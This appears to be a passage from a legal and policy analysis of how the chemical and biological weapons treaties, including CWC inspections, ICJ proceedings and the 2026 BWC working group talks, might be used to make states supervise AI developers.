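
Inspectors visiting an AI company would first need to know what they were looking for. If staff were accused of designing a nerve agent, inspectors might find laboratory notes, chemical orders or records of an automated experiment. A visit would add little if the allegation was only that a public model answered dangerous questions, because the complaining state could test the model remotely.

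The company's internal records could be more revealing, especially logs of misuse and the results of tests on unreleased models. But the CWC lets the inspected state protect sensitive information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Its verification annex allows the state to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computer systems. These measures may be reasonable at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still examine tanks and take samples, but at a software company they could hide almost everything of interest.

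The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the protected material is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might let inspectors put agreed questions to the model, or watch an employee search the logs for certain chemicals. This could work if the company cooperated and the inspection team included software specialists as well as chemists. It would be harder if the company kept its data in another country, because the inspection applies to a particular site.

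The OPCW would also learn more about the company than about the government from an inspection. When a state breaches Article VI(2) by regulating poorly, the failure occurs in a legislature or a ministry. The best evidence would be laws, budgets and correspondence about known risks, so requests for clarification suit that kind of complaint much better than inspections do.

Article XII of the CWC also allows the parties to suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures or refer a grave case to the UN. They suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after findings that it had used chemical weapons. They are unlikely to go that far against a state whose only failing is that it has no rule for AI developers. The Executive Council can instead ask the state to correct the problem by a certain date, which is more realistic.

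### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ could decide whether "necessary measures" include regulating AI developers, but it can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The BWC has no clause accepting that jurisdiction. Article XIV of the CWC allows the parties to take a dispute to the Court by mutual consent, so an accused state can refuse.

Some states have declared in advance that they accept the Court's jurisdiction over most legal disputes. If two countries have both done so and no exception applies, one could sue the other under either weapons treaty. The thesis on dispute settlement suggests that a state might also bring a claim about Resolution 1540 this way, which would help against countries that have not joined the BWC. The United Kingdom, Japan and India have made such declarations, with exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration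 in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China has none.

The complaining state probably would not have to show that the missing rules had harmed it. In the 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal, the ICJ held that any party to the Convention against Torture could demand compliance, because all the parties share an interest in it. The Gambia relied on the same principle under the Genocide Convention in its case against Myanmar. The BWC protects a similar common interest, but the Court would still need the accused state's consent to its jurisdiction.

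An advisory opinion does not need that consent. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can request one, and it requested the climate opinion by consensus. The OPCW's Executive Council or its conference of parties can also request one about the CWC if the General Assembly authorises it. Asking what the weapons treaties require of states that host AI developers would avoid a case against a single country.

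An advisory opinion from the Court is the most promising way to get an authoritative interpretation, although it would not be binding. Requesting one also carries a risk for states that want more regulation, because the Court might find that the treaties leave AI almost entirely to national discretion. Governments that favour a clear duty may prefer to negotiate one.

### The BWC talks in December 2026

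The parties are holding such a negotiation in the working group that the Ninth Review Conference created in 2022. Its seven subjects include national implementation, scientific developments, and compliance and verification. The group's penultimate session ran from 17 to 21 August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). When it ended, five negotiating days remained. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates had by then made progress on a body to review science and technology but still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers.

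The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to agree on their report that week and warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability more accessible. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the delegates were discussing a mechanism to assess scientific advances, measures to improve international cooperation, and a path towards stronger compliance and verification. Any recommendations would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 for adoption.

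The scientific mechanism could produce an official assessment of the risk from AI. The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW working group's report on AI, so a government can still say that the parties have never jointly assessed that risk. An official assessment would not create a duty to regulate, but it would make ignorance a much weaker defence. It could also help states agree on which models and abilities deserve attention.

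On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The proposal does not appear to have become one of the working group's main recommendations, which are more conventional. Trump's announcement left important questions open, including what data the system would use, who would run it and what would happen after it raised an alarm.

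An AI system could compare governments' declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and find inconsistencies that a small staff would miss. It would be less useful for proving what happened inside a laboratory, where the same equipment may be used for peaceful or hostile purposes. Trust would be another problem. In 2022 Russia rejected UN officials' statements about Ukraine, saying they relied on declarations that the UN could not verify. Analysing those declarations with an American AI model would not have answered that objection.

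A simpler tool would probably achieve more in supervising AI companies. Parties could add a question about AI models to their annual reports on national laws and let experts from other countries review the answers. This would show which governments have a responsible agency, without requiring access to a company's secrets.

### Whether governments could agree on more

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Washington think tank CEPA, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that arms control needs a shared sense of danger, which the Cuban Missile Crisis gave the nuclear powers. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States, and China might use negotiations to slow the United States down. Lewis also thinks the UN has too many members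 for the talks to start there.

These are strong objections to a new treaty that limits AI development, but they have less force against applying the BWC, because the United States, China and Russia have already accepted Article IV. Each can improve its own supervision without waiting for the others. In February 2022 China and Russia jointly called for new talks on a binding protocol with verification, the kind of agreement the United States had rejected in 2001. That call may have been partly tactical, but it is a reason to test their position in Geneva before assuming they would refuse.

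Lewis questions the danger itself, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker, so better designs from AI do not remove the main reasons against using them. This argument is more persuasive about governments than about terrorists, some of whom may accept the risk of infection. Lewis also writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. That overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War.

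The strongest sceptical argument is that verification is difficult. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in earlier efforts at control, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. AI models also have both legitimate and harmful uses, and companies can copy them far more easily than a fermentation tank. But Article V already gives every party the right to ask another government who supervises its AI developers, and a state does not need a perfect way to detect misuse before asking.
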